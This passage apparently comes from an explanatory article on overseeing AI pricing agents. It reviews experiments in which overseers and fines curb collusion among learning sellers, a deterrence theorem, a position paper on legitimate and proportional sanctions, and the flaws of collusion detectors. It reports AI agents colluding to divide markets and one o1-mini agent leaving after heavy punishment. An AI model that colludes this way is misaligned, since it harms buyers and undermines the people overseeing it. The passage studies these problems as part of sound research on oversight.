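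The share of interactions that broke a rule fell in 96% of the combinations, compared with the same kind of learning programs without an overseer. The median reduction was 11.9%, which would lower a rate of 20% to 17.6%. The effect is consistent but small, and collusion was only one of the problems the system was designed to catch.

Alqithami also proves a theorem that resembles the deterrence condition. If the interventions cost more than an offender gains, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays strictly below 100%. This is a weak guarantee, since a market that is collusive 99% of the time would satisfy it. The cost in the theorem also includes the overseer's spending on computing and data transmission, which doesn't deter an offender because the offender doesn't bear it.

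### Legitimacy, proportion and repair

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that groups of agents need sanctions that are interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, not simply more punishment. Otherwise, one punishment may set off others, or agents may not return to cooperating. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test these claims, but the experiments above give some reason to take them seriously.

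Repair matters most at the highest sanction level. A seller fined 100% of its profit keeps nothing whether it colludes or competes, so the fine no longer gives it a reason to compete. Its only reason is the prospect of keeping its profit again after some clean rounds. An agent may also leave, as the o1-mini agent described earlier did after heavy punishment.

A detector can even penalize sellers for ending their collusion. Suppose two sellers stop jointly cutting output and go back to competing. Each then raises its output by 22%. If both do so in the same round, the detector could flag the increases as a suspicious move in the same direction, and the overseer would treat them as new evidence of collusion.

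A proportionate fine depends on the harm done. The ladder in the Cournot experiment bases fines on profit and on how often the seller has offended, so a seller in the market with outputs of 80 and 5 could lose everything it earned even though buyers were paying less than under competition. The damages rule is closer to proportionate because the deduction grows with the overcharge and is zero for a seller that charges the competitive price or less. But like the regret audit, it requires a good estimate of the sellers' costs.

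Legitimacy is harder to test. The ladder does well in some respects, since its rules are public and fixed before the first round. But one of the printed notices imposes a 100% penalty rate on the second seller and lists the first as clear, although dividing a market takes two sellers. The first seller may have diversified earlier, but the second had no way to dispute the difference in treatment.

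Slides for the position paper add that people should have a say in the values built into such institutions as long as they bear the consequences. Törnberg includes accountable authority, criticism and correction among seven principles for institutions of AI agents. In a market, these principles would let the owner of a pricing agent appeal a fine and use the log as evidence. The owner of the agent that made 80 and 5 units could cite a price of 57.5, and the overseer's operator would have to explain what harm the fine was meant to prevent.
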